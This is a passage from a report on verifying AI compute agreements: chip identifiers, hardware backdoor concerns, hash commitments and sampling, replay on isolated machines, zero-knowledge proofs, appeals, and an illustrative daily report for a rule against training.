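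Giving each verifier a different identifier for the same chip would make it hard to spot an operator who presented one chip to two verifiers as two different chips. An investigator who seized a smuggled chip would also need help to find it in another country's register. A body that both verifiers trust could keep the list that matches the identifiers and release an entry only for a stated reason. These protections would fail if the verifiers shared hardware fingerprints, because those come from manufacturing differences that cannot be changed.

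### The dispute over backdoors

Some operators worry more about what else the monitoring equipment might do than about the readings. Before Nvidia released the location feature that became part of Fleet Intelligence, TRT World reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator had asked the company whether such features could act as backdoors, giving the United States hidden access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies this.

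Operators can check part of that denial themselves by reading the source code of Fleet Intelligence's agent and watching what it sends. The chip's circuits are much harder to examine. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes research that created a hidden flaw in a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon. Because the change added no parts, even an electron microscope could hardly reveal it. The paper also cites a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. Even if Nvidia is telling the truth, it may therefore have no way to prove it to a suspicious government.

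The suspicion has a precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed for telecommunications equipment in the 1990s. O'Gara and colleagues recount that the chip had a built-in backdoor through which government agencies could obtain voice messages, and that objections about privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. They suggest publishing the designs of monitoring mechanisms and having chips accept only updates that several countries have approved.

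Limiting the report restricts what a backdoor could send, though it cannot remove the backdoor. If every outgoing message has a fixed format and crosses a link that the prover can read, there is little room for stolen data. An incoming nonce could also hide a command to the chip, because nonces look random. The prover and verifier could prevent this by generating each nonce together, with the procedure that the network device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* uses for its random numbers.

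### Committing to records without revealing them

A commitment lets the prover keep its records secret but prevents it from changing them later. It works like a sealed envelope:

1. At the end of each 30-second window, the monitor saves a signed record of the readings on site.
2. The prover adds a secret random number to the record, computes a hash of both and publishes the hash.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some records at random.
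4. The prover opens the chosen records by handing over each one with its random number.
5. The verifier hashes what it receives and checks that the result matches the published hash.

The secret random number prevents the verifier from guessing a record's contents from its hash. Without it, if a record contained only a verdict of "yes" or "no", the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched. The prover must publish its hashes before it learns which windows the verifier has chosen, or it could prepare clean records for those windows. The hash doesn't show that the readings were true, so commitments still depend on the protected and signed readings discussed earlier.

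Ten thousand chips produce 28.8 million records a day. Their hashes would take up about 920 MB at 32 bytes each, but the prover doesn't have to publish them all. It can hash them in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one 32-byte hash represents the whole day. To open a record, the prover supplies the record and the approximately 25 hashes that connect it to the final one, which add about 800 bytes.

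Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips train all day, so 1 per cent of the records contain training. If the verifier opens n records, the chance that at least one of them contains training is:

1 − 0.99^n

With 299 records, this chance is 95 per cent. Those records contain about 320 kB of readings, roughly one hundred-thousandth of what the chips recorded that day. The verifier could instead open 30 records a day and reach the same chance in ten days. In that time, 100 chips each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would complete about 3.5 × 10^22 operations. This is above the monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty but far below the 10^24 operations at which its ban begins.

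A verifier that has collected a record of training must still recognise it as training. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, their classifier would flag about three of the 299 records correctly and nine wrongly. The verifier would then need another way to tell which of the 12 flagged records came from training.

### Replay on an isolated machine

One way is to rerun the declared job. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network hash everything that enters and leaves the servers, while the prover keeps the original data. When the verifier picks a hash, the prover loads the matching data, the model and the settings it used into an isolated facility on site, where computers repeat the calculation and check whether it gives the recorded output.

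The prover and the verifier each supply a computer that they trust, and nothing leaves the room unless the two agree. There are three ways to fail:

- If the prover cannot produce data that matches the hash, it has failed the check.
- If the calculation gives a different output, the prover may have lied about the job, or there may be a technical fault, so the two sides investigate.
- If the two computers disagree, no result leaves the room, and the disagreement itself starts an investigation.

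A dishonest computer could leak one bit of information by failing on purpose, so the design treats failures as suspicious once they exceed a set limit.

Replay exposes far more data to the machines in the room than telemetry does, including prompts, answers and weights. The verifier's staff should see only a result such as "match", but the prover has to trust that nothing else leaves the room. Replay also provides much more specific evidence. It can show that a particular approved model produced a particular answer from a particular prompt, while a telemetry classifier can only indicate that a job looked like inference.

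Replay could also help separate inference from training by input size. A prompt of a million tokens is a few megabytes. To repeat one training step of a model with a trillion weights, the machine would need the weights and the optimizer's data, about 14 TB at 14 bytes per weight. If the rule allowed only approved models and small inputs, a job that needed terabytes of new data would stand out. A prover could still try to split training into small pieces, so the verifier would also have to control what the chips keep in memory between jobs.

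The extra computing can be modest. An isolated facility with 1 per cent of the data centre's computing power could repeat one job in a thousand, even if its less efficient machines needed ten times as much computing power for each job. Getting exactly the same result is harder, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that if the verifier tolerates these small differences, a prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent this. DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

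### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would give the verifier the same assurance without an isolated machine. The prover commits to a model, an input and an output, then computes a proof that the model produces that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof, but it reveals nothing else about the model, input or output.

With present methods, proving that a language model produced a given token can take about a million times as long as producing the token. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore treats these proofs as a second option, to adopt if they improve.

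Proving only a random sample of tokens would take much less computing power than proving them all. Suppose 10,000 chips generate 2,000 tokens a second each, or about 1.7 × 10^12 a day, and the operator sets aside 0.1 per cent of its computing power for proofs. If proving a token takes a million times as much computation as generating it, the operator could prove one token in a billion, or about 1,700 a day. If 1 per cent of the tokens did not come from the declared model, 299 proofs would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

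But a token also depends on the text before it. If each proof had to repeat the calculation for 10,000 earlier tokens, the operator could complete only about one proof every six days. The operator could avoid this by also committing to the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens, so each proof covers only one new step.

A proof about the telemetry classifier should take much less computation than a proof about the model. If each of the classifier's 400 trees applied about 20 tests, classifying one window of telemetry would take about 8,000 comparisons, while a model with 32 billion weights performs about 64 billion operations for every token. The prover could prove that a committed record leads to the verdict "no training" without revealing the readings. The proof would also have to cover how the features were calculated, and the verdict could still be wrong if the classifier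 made a mistake.

| Method | What the verifier learns | Who handles the secret data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening telemetry records | All readings for a few half-minutes | The verifier, for the chosen records | The classifier's errors remain |
| Replay | Whether a declared job gives the recorded output | Isolated machines on site | Extra computers, exact repeatability and a guarded room |
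| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's output | Whether a committed model gives the recorded output | The prover only | About a million times the original calculation |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a verdict | What the classifier decides about a committed record | The prover only | Probably much less, but the classifier's errors remain |

Replay and proofs show that a declared job ran as described, but not that the chips did nothing else. The verifier therefore still needs power, timing or memory measurements to look for undeclared work.

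### Appeals and new kinds of violation

A report that reveals almost nothing also provides almost no evidence for settling a dispute. If a classifier reports that a chip was training at 3 p.m., the operator insists it was processing long prompts, and the site has deleted the readings, neither side can prove its case. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that a mismatch does not itself show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a random memory fault. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, but accepting every excuse would make it safe to cheat. The paper therefore recommends that both sides agree beforehand on how an investigation would proceed and how much the prover would have to reveal at each stage.

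Keeping committed readings on site allows appeals without giving the verifier the readings in advance. An operator who believes an alarm is false can disclose the record to the verifier, and the hash shows that nobody changed it after the accusation. The site must keep its records for longer than the appeal period.

New kinds of violation are harder to detect, because a classifier's verdict does not reveal a disguise that the classifier cannot recognise. If researchers discover the disguise later, the verifier can search for earlier cases only if the original readings still exist. Keeping the readings also deters cheating, because the prover would have to fool both the current classifier and every later version that might examine them.

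The same archive would let a future government extract information that the operator never agreed to disclose. For example, it could use a new classifier to infer the size of a company's models or the working hours of its customers. O'Gara and colleagues recommend disclosing only precisely specified data, with the owner's knowledge and consent, and to as few people as possible. For the archive, this would mean that both sides must approve each new classifier before it runs, including what it may look for and what it may release.

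How much the site needs to record also depends on the rule. A simple rule against training requires much less than one that allows only approved models or bans certain uses. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals, such as a site's share of training and inference, would be too coarse for the second kind of rule, so its design commits to evidence that can identify every forward pass.

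### A minimum report for one rule

Suppose the rule allows 10,000 registered chips to run existing models but forbids them to update any model's weights. The following report is an untested illustration based on the figures above.

| Part of the scheme | Content |
|---|---|
| Measured | Nine counters on every chip, once a second |
| Stays on site for 90 days | All readings, the verdict for each 30-second window, and the operator's description of each job |
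| Released once a day | For each hour, the number of chips with an alarm and the number that sent no readings; the day's total of flagged windows; one hash for all records; a hash of the classifier; a signature |
| Triggers closer inspection | At least 15 flagged windows on one chip in an hour; an unusual rise in the daily total; missing readings that the operator cannot explain; a record that does not match its hash |

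The site would have to store about 2.8 TB. The report for all 10,000 chips would take up less than 250 bytes a day, and it would not include power levels, memory use, customers or the identity of any chip.

The limit of 15 flags is set between the earlier estimates of about four flags an hour for a chip doing permitted work and 29 for one that alternates between generating rollouts and training. If the errors were independent, the whole site would have about one false alarm a day. Chips that only generate rollouts would not trigger an alarm, but the rule does not depend on detecting them.

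The daily total of flagged windows lets the verifier detect training that the operator spreads thinly across many chips. An operator who trained for three minutes an hour on every chip would usually stay below 15 flags on each one. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the training would still reach 10^24 operations in about two months. But the daily total would rise from about 880,000 flagged windows to 2.3 million.

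Missing readings should not automatically lead to an accusation, because chips also fail in normal use. At one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, about five of the 10,000 chips would fail on an ordinary day. The operator would have to account for each failed chip, and an inspector could ask to see a few of them.

An isolated machine on site would also check that the report has not been falsified. Each day it would open 30 random records, verify their signatures and hashes, and repeat the classification. It would release only the number of records that passed. If the operator had changed the classification of 1 per cent of records, the machine would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered record within ten days.

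An alarm would lead to more disclosure one step at a time:

1. The isolated machine compares the chip's readings with those of approved programs. If they match the program that the operator declared, the case ends there.
2. If they do not match, the operator gives the verifier the chip's identifier and a description of the job, and the isolated machine replays a random sample of the job.
3. If the replay fails, or the operator cannot supply the data, inspectors examine the chip and receive its full readings for the hours in question.
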